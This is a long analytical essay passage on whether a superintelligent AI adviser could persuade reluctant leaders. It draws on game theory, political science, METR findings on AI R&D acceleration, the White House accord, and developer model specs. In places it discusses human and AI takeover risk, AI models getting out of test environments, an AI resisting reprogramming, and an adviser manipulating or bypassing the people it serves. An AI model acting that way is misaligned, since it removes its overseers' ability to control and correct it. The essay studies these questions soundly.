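The probe agreement could fail in the same way. Both presidents may believe a race would be a disaster. But if a country could launch in secret and nobody could catch the probe afterwards, each would have reason to doubt the other's promise, and perhaps to launch first.

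### Vetoes and coalitions

A deal that both presidents could keep would still need approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, so the adviser needs to win over the 67th most favourable senator, who may be much harder to persuade than the president. President Woodrow Wilson already supported the League of Nations, but the Senate rejected the treaty that created it. In March 1920, a version with added reservations fell seven votes short after Wilson had urged his supporters to vote against it.

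Every veto player has their own b and c. Suppose the adviser convinces everyone in Washington that the danger from a probe race is 80% likely. The president would act at 30% and most senators at 60%, so they are ready to act. But a committee chair whose state builds the probes would lose more from the agreement than he could gain, so more evidence won't change his position, and he can keep the agreement from reaching a vote. The adviser must find a way to bypass him or offer him enough to support it.

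Leaders who face no formal veto still depend on other people. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors argue that leaders mainly serve their winning coalition, the people whose support they need to stay in power. In a dictatorship the coalition may be a few hundred generals, officials and businesspeople, while in a democracy it includes millions of voters.

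The size of the coalition affects which policies benefit the leader. Imagine a leader who can spend 1,000 points on favours for the coalition or on a public project that gives everyone in the country 1 point. If the coalition has 100 members, each gets 10 points from favours, so the leader would be unwise to choose the project. If it has 10,000 members, each gets only a tenth of a point from favours, and the project is better for the leader as well as the country. Other political scientists have challenged the book's statistical evidence, but the basic incentive is hard to deny.

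Persuading a leader who depends on a small coalition may therefore achieve very little. A dictator who accepts the adviser's case and cuts off the generals' favours to pay for pandemic defences may soon be out of office, and the generals will choose a successor who thinks differently. An adviser that understood this would have to warn the dictator, who might then be less willing to follow the advice.

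### Would people heed a warning about losing power?

In a 2025 dispute on AI forums, people applied many of these ideas to a slower danger. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover. These systems serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought, which AI could gradually replace.

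Greenblatt's answer was to give people aligned AI representatives, which would warn their users in time to act if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Others who shared his optimism added that people with power want to keep it. If a board member asked an AI whether a reorganisation would leave the board powerless and the AI said yes, self-interest alone would lead the member to vote against it.

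Critics pointed out that governments have not done enough about climate change despite decades of warnings from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the research. They argued that aligned AI representatives could give equally good warnings and still fail to get governments to do enough. One optimist answered that the IPCC's current projections are less bleak than the critics suggest, and asked how the world had become so prosperous if people were as bad at coordinating as the critics believed.

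Climate change is good evidence that accurate warnings are often not enough. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligent adviser, which could also do work that isn't the IPCC's job, such as negotiating, drafting laws and answering each minister's questions. When scientists warned that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production. The science was no more certain than climate science is today, but relatively few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were affordable. Replacing fossil fuels means changing most of the world's economy, and each country pays for its own cuts while sharing the benefits with everyone else. The difference in cost probably explains more of the difference in governments' responses than the quality of the advice does.

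The optimists' example of the board member works because she can protect herself by voting against one plan. Competition makes it harder for people to protect themselves. One critic imagined two rival teams of people and AI. The first lets its AI do whatever will make the team most powerful, while the second insists that people stay in charge. The critic expected the first team to win and its human members to lose control. Even if both teams foresaw this, each might hand over control for fear that the other would do it first. An optimist replied that people can safely let AI make the decisions as long as they still own the profits. That seems right for a company with secure legal rights, but less so for a government or an army, which may have no higher authority to protect its owners. The optimists also accepted that their argument might not hold for problems that need coordination.

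Kulveit thinks individual representatives would struggle most with coordination. A corporation's AI systems can share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal representatives would each serve someone who wants something different. A commenter under his post disagreed, arguing that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, but the citizens of a large country mostly lack shared values.

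Good advice also does little for people who have nothing to bargain with. A commenter under Greenblatt's post asked what an AI representative should tell a low-paid worker whom robots have completely outclassed. The worker may understand the situation perfectly and still have no way to improve it. Another commenter replied that powerful politicians and companies compete with one another and need allies, so some of them may want the worker's support. This is a fair point as long as the worker's vote still counts.

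### Could the adviser change the payoffs?

The discussion so far has mostly treated the leader's gains and losses as fixed. A defender of the "just persuade them" argument can fairly object that a superintelligence could change them. If a president stood to lose by acting on the evidence, it could do more than repeat that evidence. It could look for a deal, design a treaty that rivals could rely on, offer everyone a share of new wealth, or win over the voters and allies whom the president fears.

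An adviser that could search through millions of possible policy packages would surely find deals that human negotiators miss, and this may be its most valuable political skill. Suppose a policy would give 100 million people $20 each and cost 1,000 business owners $1 million each. The public would gain $2 billion, but the owners would lose $1 billion, so the owners fight it. If the government taxed away $12 of each person's gain and gave the owners the resulting $1.2 billion, everyone would come out ahead.

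However, owners who expect compensation have reason to exaggerate their losses. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no perfect solution. If a buyer and a seller each have private knowledge of what something is worth to them, and either can walk away, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In the standard textbook case, the best possible procedure secures about 84% of the available gains. A more intelligent adviser cannot raise that figure unless it can find out what the parties are hiding, for example by studying the owners' accounts.

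Getting 84% of the gains would still be much better than ordinary politics. But someone needs the authority to spend the $1.2 billion, and voters may dislike paying people to stop obstructing a good policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow would class such payments as incentives, which they distinguish from persuasion. An adviser that relies on deals needs money or political favours to offer, as well as good arguments.

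**Making promises enforceable.** AI could help rivals monitor a treaty. If they could detect a secret launch early enough to respond, the probe agreement would be much easier to trust. Monitoring helps less when the victim of a broken promise is too weak to respond.

Fearon suggests that in that case the rising country could give up some of the sources of its future strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals make matching gains in territory. In the ten-year example, the rising country would have to hold its later chance of winning a war to about 55%, instead of 90%, and give up its whole share in the first year. It would still end up with about 60 points, compared with the 40 it could expect from fighting. An adviser could work out such terms and might persuade both leaders that they were fair.

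For AI, the equivalent might be joint control of data centres, or equal access to the most capable models. A country that expected to win the race would have to give up a lot, and such deals tend to expire once the winner is known. The alternative is to create an enforcer, perhaps an AI system with the power to punish either side. But a system strong enough to punish a superpower could also threaten it, and each government would need to be sure that the other had not secretly gained control of the system.

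**Sharing abundance.** MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion could produce enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. Compensating almost anyone who loses from a policy should then be cheap. A committee chair worried about jobs in his state might accept a guarantee that everyone there would be rich.

Abundance is much less helpful when people want things that can't be multiplied. There can be only one president of the United States, and two countries can't both be the most powerful in the world. A leader who cares about office, status or national independence may turn down any amount of money.

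A larger prize doesn't remove the commitment problem either. If the prize in the ten-year example were ten times as large and the losses from war stayed the same, the declining country could expect 490 points from fighting now and at most 180 from waiting. The real outcome might be better, because extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. A very rich country has little to gain by taking its neighbour's last 1%, and the neighbour might be content with 1% of an enormous economy. But the neighbour would still have to trust the richer country to keep paying, which is the same commitment problem.

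**Persuading everyone else.** If a president is afraid of voters or party allies, the adviser could try to persuade them too. This directly addresses the coalition's hold over the president, because she risks much less by adopting a policy her supporters like. In a democracy, it is probably the most natural way to deal with a reluctant leader, and legislators are easier to persuade when they hear the same thing from their constituents.

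But whole populations are harder to persuade than a minister. Most people won't have a long conversation about treaty law, and in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half the effect on opinions had worn off after a month. Opponents would have persuasive AI too. The public would also have to accept an AI that campaigned for policies, and they may not if it appears to serve the president's narrow interests.

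Voters have thresholds too. In the compensation example, each member of the public could believe the adviser's whole case and still not change their vote for $20, while the owners would spend heavily to protect their $1 million. AI representatives could reduce this imbalance by following the issue, writing to legislators and joining campaigns with almost no effort from the people they serve. They would have the most effect on policies like this one, where many people gain too little to find fighting worth their time, and less where informed voters want different things, as coal miners and the residents of low-lying islands may even when they agree about the climate.

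## Would there be enough time?

Leaders who trust the adviser and want to follow its advice may still not have time to persuade people, make a decision, pass laws and build whatever the policy requires before dangers arrive. An intelligence explosion could make dangers arrive perhaps ten times as fast, but people would still think, argue and vote at roughly their usual pace.

### Why politics would fall behind

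If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. But a speed-up in technology alone would leave people less time to think about each invention. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century with all the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

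In their compressed version of the century, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother, the president, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". An AI adviser could have set out every option in minutes, which would surely have helped. But several of the president's advisers first favoured air strikes and came to support a blockade only after days of argument. Nobody knows how much faster people can do that kind of rethinking when they have better advice.

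Rules cause delays too. In 2020 an FDA committee met to consider emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one reason may be that the FDA must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A superintelligence could have analysed the trial data in an afternoon, but the FDA would still have had to give at least 15 days' notice.

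### Dangers that come before the adviser

Creating some dangers takes less capable AI than giving good political advice does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI may be able to disrupt public debate before it can help anyone govern the disruption. If people have spent two years surrounded by persuasive falsehoods before the adviser is available, they will be suspicious of anything an AI tells them.

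An early power grab by humans would be worse. Suppose a president uses AI well short of superintelligence to track opponents, find compromising information about judges, and do the work of anyone who refuses to cooperate. The president then cancels the next election and controls superintelligence when it arrives a year later. Shulman told Wiblin that democracies have survived partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to go along with a coup, and that AI could replace many of them.

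That superintelligence could be perfectly aligned and still be under the control of the president, the person it most needed to restrain. If it were simply obedient, it would help the president stay in power. If it cared somewhat about the public good, it might object, but the president could then have it retrained or use another system. Shulman noted that an AI's refusal to overthrow democracy is of little use if the AI won't also resist an illegal attempt to reprogram it. Someone would have to build that resistance into AI systems before the power grab.

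MacAskill and Moorhouse think the risk of a human takeover comes earlier than the risk of an AI takeover, because AI systems can seize power more easily when they are helping willing people who already have some. This seems right, although the president's opponents would have AI too, and might use it to expose the plot. We can only guess how likely such a power grab is. If one succeeded, the "just persuade them" argument would depend on talking a dictator into giving up power, which is about the hardest case for persuasion.

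### Chances that close early

The best chance to deal with a danger may come well before the danger arrives. Countries are now setting the rules and norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.

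One proposal is for a new space treaty to require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Hardly anyone in space law pays attention to such missions, so governments might accept the clause without much argument. Once companies have built the probes and found investors, the adviser would have to persuade people to give up something they already expect to own.

Precedents are not permanent. The United States has withdrawn from two major arms-control treaties since 2000, and the Outer Space Treaty may have lasted partly because few countries could do anything that would test it. A superintelligent adviser might persuade governments to replace a bad rule, but by the time it arrives, some of the people who have come to benefit from the rule may be able to block the change.

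Other opportunities close early because the work they require takes years. New institutions need staff, buildings and procedures, and treaties must be negotiated. People also need time to learn. A minister who first hears of digital minds or interstellar probes in the middle of an intelligence explosion may lack the background to judge her AI adviser's advice about them, even if the adviser is a superb tutor. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would dramatically shorten all of these delays.

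Fixed terms of office also limit how quickly a country can change course. If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, a US president's four-year term would contain forty years of technological change, as if the winner of the 1984 election had governed until 2025. Voters who chose a president over taxes and immigration might then be governed by that president's views on who should control superintelligence.

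The adviser could help whoever is in office, but leaders will ask it for different things: one may want a settlement that benefits everyone, while another may want to crush a rival. By the time the adviser exists, it may be too late to choose which of them is in office. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about the heads of AI companies, since replacing a chief executive can take months or years.

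### Sharing power before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China agreeing, before either has built superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

A simple calculation shows why both might sign. Suppose each country values a share s of the world's power and resources at √s, so that having everything is worth 1 and each additional gain matters less than the one before. If one country has a 20% chance of winning the race and taking everything, the race is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 to it. A guaranteed 20% share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, so it would much prefer the agreement.

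The stronger country also gains. Its 80% chance of winning everything is worth 0.80, while a guaranteed 80% share is worth √0.8, or about 0.89. But once it has won, signing would reduce the value of what it has from 1 to about 0.89, so it would have no selfish reason to sign.

The opportunity shrinks gradually as the race becomes more predictable. A country with probability p of winning will accept any guaranteed share larger than p², because the square root of that share is then larger than p. Once both countries have received the least they would accept, the share left to bargain over is

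1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

| Leading country's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the other would accept | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | None |

This is a serious problem for the "just persuade them" argument, because the arrival of a superintelligent adviser may reveal who has won the race. If only one country has the adviser, there may be little uncertainty left to make both sides want a deal. If both countries get one at about the same time, the race may still be open, and the advisers could help them reach a deal.

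An adviser that arrived after the race could still appeal to the winner's generosity. By the same square-root rule, giving up 1% would lower the winner's welfare by only 0.005 and raise the loser's by 0.10. A winner that gave the loser's welfare even 6% as much weight as its own would prefer giving up that 1% to giving up nothing. It would need a weight of about 24% to prefer giving up 20%. So persuasion might well get the loser something, but probably much less than it could have secured beforehand.

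The case for an early deal also has weaknesses. If countries value power in direct proportion to their share, a guaranteed 20% is worth as much as a 20% chance of everything, and neither side gains by signing. A leader who mainly wants to be the most powerful person in the world may even prefer the gamble. The eventual winner would also have reason to break its promise, which is the commitment problem again.

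Shulman also told Wiblin that a country that is behind in AI can't easily check what the leader's systems will do, and that the leader may refuse to hand them over for inspection because they are the source of its bargaining power. He suggested that the weaker country could use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger system, since checking an argument is often easier than finding one. That might settle some important questions, but he did not expect it to work as well as a system that both sides fully trusted.

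A similar opportunity exists within countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain such control, those people will have more reason to oppose restrictions on it.

### A sample timeline

The table gives an illustrative timeline for the agreement on interstellar probes. All the durations are invented. The middle column assumes that leaders trust the adviser and use it at every stage.

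| Stage | Ordinary pace (months) | With the adviser (months) | Why it still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out good terms | 12 | 0.5 | Officials read and question the proposals |
| Persuade the leaders | 2 | 1 | Leaders have other crises and consult their allies |
| Negotiate between governments | 24 | 6 | Rivals test each other and seek approval at home |
| Draft, translate and check the text | 4 | 0.5 | Each government's lawyers want to review it |
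| Ratify the treaty | 12 | 8 | Legislatures hold hearings, take breaks and face elections |
| Build a monitoring system | 24 | 12 | People build telescopes and train inspectors |
| Total | 78 | 28 | |

On these numbers the adviser saves more than four years, but making it even more intelligent would save little beyond that. If working out the terms and drafting the text took no time, the total would fall only from 28 months to 27, because almost all the remaining time depends on human schedules and physical construction.

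Governments could save more time by building the monitoring system while legislatures debated the treaty, which would cut the total to 20 months. Robots might also shorten the construction. But the effects of persuasion tend to fade within months, so the adviser would have to keep leaders and legislators convinced throughout.

Whether 28 months is quick enough depends on the danger. If technology is advancing at ten times its usual pace, the world will go through about 23 years' worth of change in that time. Probes to other stars might still be years away when the treaty takes effect, but someone might develop a new kind of biological weapon in a small laboratory within a few months, far too soon for the treaty to stop it.

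### How fast are AI and policy moving now?

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

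The exact speed-up is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

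Doubling the pace of progress is well short of the tenfold speed-up in the thought experiments, but progress may accelerate further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. She also estimates, very roughly, that researchers must work about ten times as fast to double overall progress, because they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. At that speed, they would in effect have ten days for every day that passed outside the company.

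If the one-year extrapolation is right, American voters have already elected the president and Congress who would receive the adviser's first recommendations. But a naive extrapolation is a weak basis for a forecast, especially when it depends on a recent acceleration continuing to compound.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Advising a president on a treaty is one of those tasks. AI could therefore become superhuman at writing software or designing molecules well before it becomes a superhuman political adviser, and some of the dangers would arrive before the adviser did.

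Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several disclosures that AI models had got into computer systems outside their test environments. The two-page agreement calls for internal safety controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

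The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

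The January deadline falls about four months after the signing. If METR's central estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is right and continues to hold, Anthropic's models will progress as much in that time as they would have in about eight months at the old rate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, which would mean about five or twelve months of progress.

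Four months is quick by political standards, but the signatories avoided most of the slow stages in the sample timeline because no legislature had to vote and no foreign government had to agree. To turn the accord into law, which its text says may eventually make sense, they would have to go through some of those stages.

### Could politics speed up?

A defender of the "just persuade them" argument can reply that AI will speed up politics too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI diplomats that negotiate for rival governments. Each could use its government's secrets during the talks, report only the final deal and forget everything else. If both governments trusted these systems, they might agree on terms in days instead of months.

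Leaders would still have to approve the deal and win support for it at home. In the March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked MacAskill whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members taking turns. MacAskill thought this might help but would probably not come close to what was needed, and agreed that even arranging it would probably take too long. Governments could save a great deal of time by letting AI make decisions without waiting for people, but officials would then be handing over authority instead of being persuaded, and someone would first have to make it legal.

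Another reply is that superintelligence may arrive more slowly. Leicht expects years to pass between the widespread use of human-level AI and superintelligence, partly because companies will need time to build computing capacity and researchers may need new breakthroughs. In that case, a very good adviser that was not yet superintelligent could help with many decisions before the most dangerous ones had to be made. METR's findings make this gradual path look less certain but do not rule it out.

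People could also slow AI down deliberately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes a grim view of METR's findings, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the AI companies could still choose to stop, or others could stop them. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself repeatedly.) MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage. They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers used up some of the easy improvements now, later progress might be less sudden, and people would have good AI advice for longer before the hardest decisions.

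Shulman told Wiblin that a pause would be most valuable when AI was close to automating AI research. He said that having six months for safety work at that point, instead of two, could make an enormous difference. He opposed an early voluntary pause, partly because the most cautious companies would lose ground to the least cautious. He was more favourable to a binding agreement among all the great powers.

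A pause could leave enough time for persuasion in many cases, but someone has to agree to it soon enough. One company can stop its own work quickly, but a pause that binds rival countries requires much of the same persuasion, negotiation and monitoring as the probe agreement, while each side fears falling behind. A six-month pause would also cover less than a quarter of the 28 months in the sample timeline.

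The most promising reply is that politics speeds up when people can see the danger. Shulman expected much greater political momentum once there was clear evidence of spectacular AI capabilities. Governments can move fast in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over COVID-19. An adviser with a well-designed policy ready at such a moment could get it adopted quickly, even if earlier attempts had failed.

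But people have to notice the evidence in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that each advance may look too modest by itself to convince people that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a clear trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. People can still miss a trigger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this in November, almost four months later.

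Leicht also expects politicians to become much more open to drastic measures once human-level AI is in wide use, but he is more worried about what they will do. Some measures could be prudent and others disastrous. For example, mass unemployment might lead to a crackdown on AI, or a country that thought it was falling behind might attack a rival. Leicht expects so many alarms about different problems that officials will struggle to tell which ones matter. Even the right alarm may come too late for a government that lacks the staff and expertise to respond.

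An honest adviser could help with some of this by ranking the alarms and warning against panic. But leaders willing to act on good advice within days may be just as willing to act on bad advice, and other persuasive systems will be competing for their attention. Hasty decisions can also last a long time. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the use of military force against those responsible, with only one member voting against. The authorisation had no expiry date, and later presidents used it to justify fighting groups that had not existed in 2001.

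## Would the adviser be permitted to try?

A president who has decided against the agreement on interstellar probes can tell the adviser to drop the subject. Whether it then stops, keeps arguing or takes its case to the voters depends on its design, its users' instructions, the law and its own values. The "just persuade them" argument works only if all of these allow the adviser to campaign for a policy that its listener resists. People can easily overlook this condition because "could it persuade them?" sounds like a question about ability alone.

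### From answering to manipulating

An adviser could try to influence the president in milder or stronger ways.

| What the adviser does | Example |
|---|---|
| Answers when asked | The president asks how a probe race might end, and the adviser tells her |
| Volunteers a warning | She asks only about the launch budget, and it adds that a race could end badly |
| Argues persistently | It raises the matter every month after she has said no |
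| Goes over her head | It takes its case to voters, senators or rival governments without her consent |
| Manipulates | It hides unfavourable polls, or frightens her with a threat it knows is unlikely |

An uninformed president needs very little of this. Answering her questions is enough if she knows what to ask, and one unprompted warning may be enough if she doesn't.

If she suspects the adviser of working for a rival launch company, she will discount its arguments no matter how many it makes. People she trusts would have to inspect and question it, so it needs its owner's permission to be examined by outsiders more than it needs permission to argue.

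A president who has to please donors is harder to persuade. The adviser might find her a better offer than theirs or get her to care more about the public, and either could take months of persistence. If both fail, the pressure has to come from people who can hurt her more than the donors can, and the adviser can reach them only by bypassing her.

A president who wants the agreement but can't get it through the Senate will happily send the adviser to talk to senators. But the senators haven't consented to this, and they may not welcome a government AI that lobbies them.

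None of these cases strictly requires manipulation, but it becomes tempting when honest evidence can't bring a leader to act, because evidence can move a rational listener only so far. Manipulation can also be hard to recognise because it doesn't require lying. An adviser might, for example, mention only the favourable polls. One test is whether the method would still work if the president could see exactly what the adviser was doing, and citing polls selectively fails that test.

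The weak version of the argument therefore needs only an adviser that can answer questions and give warnings. The strong version also has to work for the president who has donors, so it needs an adviser that can persist and sometimes bypass a leader.

### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The latest version, released on 29 October 2026 with the announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another of the values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. A user can ask it to take a side, but it should not assume that the user wants it to.

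OpenAI's Model Spec allows unprompted warnings. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But even if the model expects the user to change their mind eventually, it must leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and sums up OpenAI's position as warning people who are being foolish and then letting them be foolish.

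The president could probably also order the adviser not to mention probes again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Going over her head looks clearly prohibited, because the model must support human oversight. Mowshowitz also points to a new note that it should not get round a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so an adviser ordered to keep its advice private could not ask another AI system to leak it.

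OpenAI's first draft of its Model Spec, from May 2024, sounded stricter. Its default behaviours included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (listed in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). OpenAI has since added red lines, which are in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) and have not changed this year. These commit the company to preventing the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy.

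An earlier version of the Spec also had worked examples of political persuasion. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of whether AI models follow their makers' published rules, reproduces them. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two young daughters, who cares about AI policy, is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The bad answer immediately argues that Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy. The good answer declines to tailor political persuasion to him, then gives him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate.

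The difference is smaller than it looks, because the good answer still suggests what might matter to him as a parent. A similar rule would do little to limit the adviser's influence on the president, since experiments suggest that tailoring arguments to the listener adds very little. It would matter more in the Senate. The rule prohibited content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people, and in another example the model refuses to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. The adviser could write a rousing speech for the agreement, but not a letter exploiting one senator's fear of looking weak.

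Models don't always follow such rules. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied with the company's Spec in 79% of tests on average, and less often in those on political manipulation. That model is now old, but OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully reflect the Spec either. The AI judges in these tests also applied some rules too literally, marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency because the rule called for generic advice and a disclaimer. A cautious rule about political advice, applied just as literally, could discourage an adviser from giving a president a blunt warning when one was needed.

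Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and less on rules, but it sets similar limits. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, Anthropic treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. Because Claude talks to so many people, it should be wary of promoting its own views, and by default it should not volunteer opinions on contentious political issues. It can object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but for now Anthropic wants it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing to outsiders.

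Both companies would therefore let the adviser answer questions and, in many cases, give warnings. They would give it some room to persist, but almost none to go over a leader's head. The companies wrote these rules for today's products and could change them before superintelligence arrives, or a government could commission an adviser with its own rules. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think early specifications could set standards that carry over to superintelligent advisers.

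### What the law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

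An honest briefing is clearly lawful under this test, however persuasive. The ban is narrower than the developers' own rules. It might not cover an adviser that tricked a president into signing a beneficial treaty, unless someone could show significant harm. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which could include much of what a head of government would ask about.

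The adviser could face different legal obstacles when it talks to the public. US law, for example, has long restricted federal agencies' spending on campaigns that urge citizens to lobby Congress. Those restrictions might apply to an adviser that belonged to an agency, even if it had the president's approval.

### The dilemma of the restrained adviser

An adviser restrained enough for officials to trust may lack the means to overcome firm resistance. It might succeed if it were free to use any means, but few people would then call it aligned, and few governments would knowingly let it advise their ministers.

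*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) suggests how gentle a restrained adviser might be. The note, from Forethought, the research nonprofit where MacAskill works, offers draft rules, sample answers and what it describes as very tentative conclusions. In one sample, an aide to a senator on the health committee asks which two or three of about a dozen bills she should prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state, and her seat isn't especially safe. In the ideal answer, the AI recommends bills that fit those criteria. It then flags "separately" that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously, concedes that the bill isn't a political winner, and returns to the aide's question.

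This is honest and unlikely to annoy anyone. It is also much milder than the 16 reports on pandemic preparedness that governments mostly failed to act on in the decade before COVID-19. The adviser does have the advantage of speaking at the moment of decision, and the aide might mention the bill to her boss. But if the senator says no, the draft rules allow the adviser to do little else.

In another sample, an executive at OpenAI calls the alignment team's worries "sci-fi nonsense" and wants help justifying a minimal share of computing power for that team. The ideal adviser says that it disagrees and why, then gives a reasonable and honest justification. Under Forethought's draft, the adviser should help with things it disagrees with, as long as they don't breach its rules against causing harm, because the decision belongs to the user. By the same principle, if the president rejected the probe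 agreement, the adviser would tell her that the agreement was wise and then help write her speech against it.

A less accommodating adviser is possible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast an adviser that happily helps a politician advance narrow self-interest with one that refuses and advises only on achieving outcomes that are good for society. Suppose the president asks how to kill the agreement without losing votes. The first adviser would tell her, which would strengthen political resistance. The second would refuse, but she could ask another system and stop consulting this one. The second adviser would also lose one of the best ways of winning leaders over, since Shulman's adviser gains influence partly by helping them get re-elected.

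Giving an adviser more freedom to push helps only while leaders keep listening. In an invented example, 80% of reluctant leaders would consult a restrained adviser, which would persuade 40% of them, or 32% of all reluctant leaders. A ruthless adviser might persuade 90% of its listeners, but if only 20% of leaders would tolerate it, it would persuade 18% overall. A moderately pushy adviser that 60% would tolerate, and that persuaded 60% of those, would do best, at 36%. Moderate pushiness may well work better than either extreme, but most reluctant leaders would remain unpersuaded.

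MacAskill also favours a middle position. In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin told him that many people get "the creeps" from the idea of an AI that weighs their request against its own plan for improving them, and might not want to use one programmed by people with very different values. MacAskill answered that AI could nudge people towards what they would want on reflection, or towards things that clearly benefit society and that they don't much mind about, but that it shouldn't go as far as telling them that Kantian ethics is true.

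They also discussed a safety argument for giving AI no agenda. If such an AI tried to manipulate someone, that would be an obvious sign that something had gone wrong, whereas the same behaviour from an AI with prosocial aims would be ambiguous. MacAskill imagined an AI insisting that people must speed up AI development for big ethical reasons. Its listeners would struggle to tell whether the reasons were correct or the AI was serving itself. A president whose adviser kept pressing her to sign a treaty would have the same difficulty.

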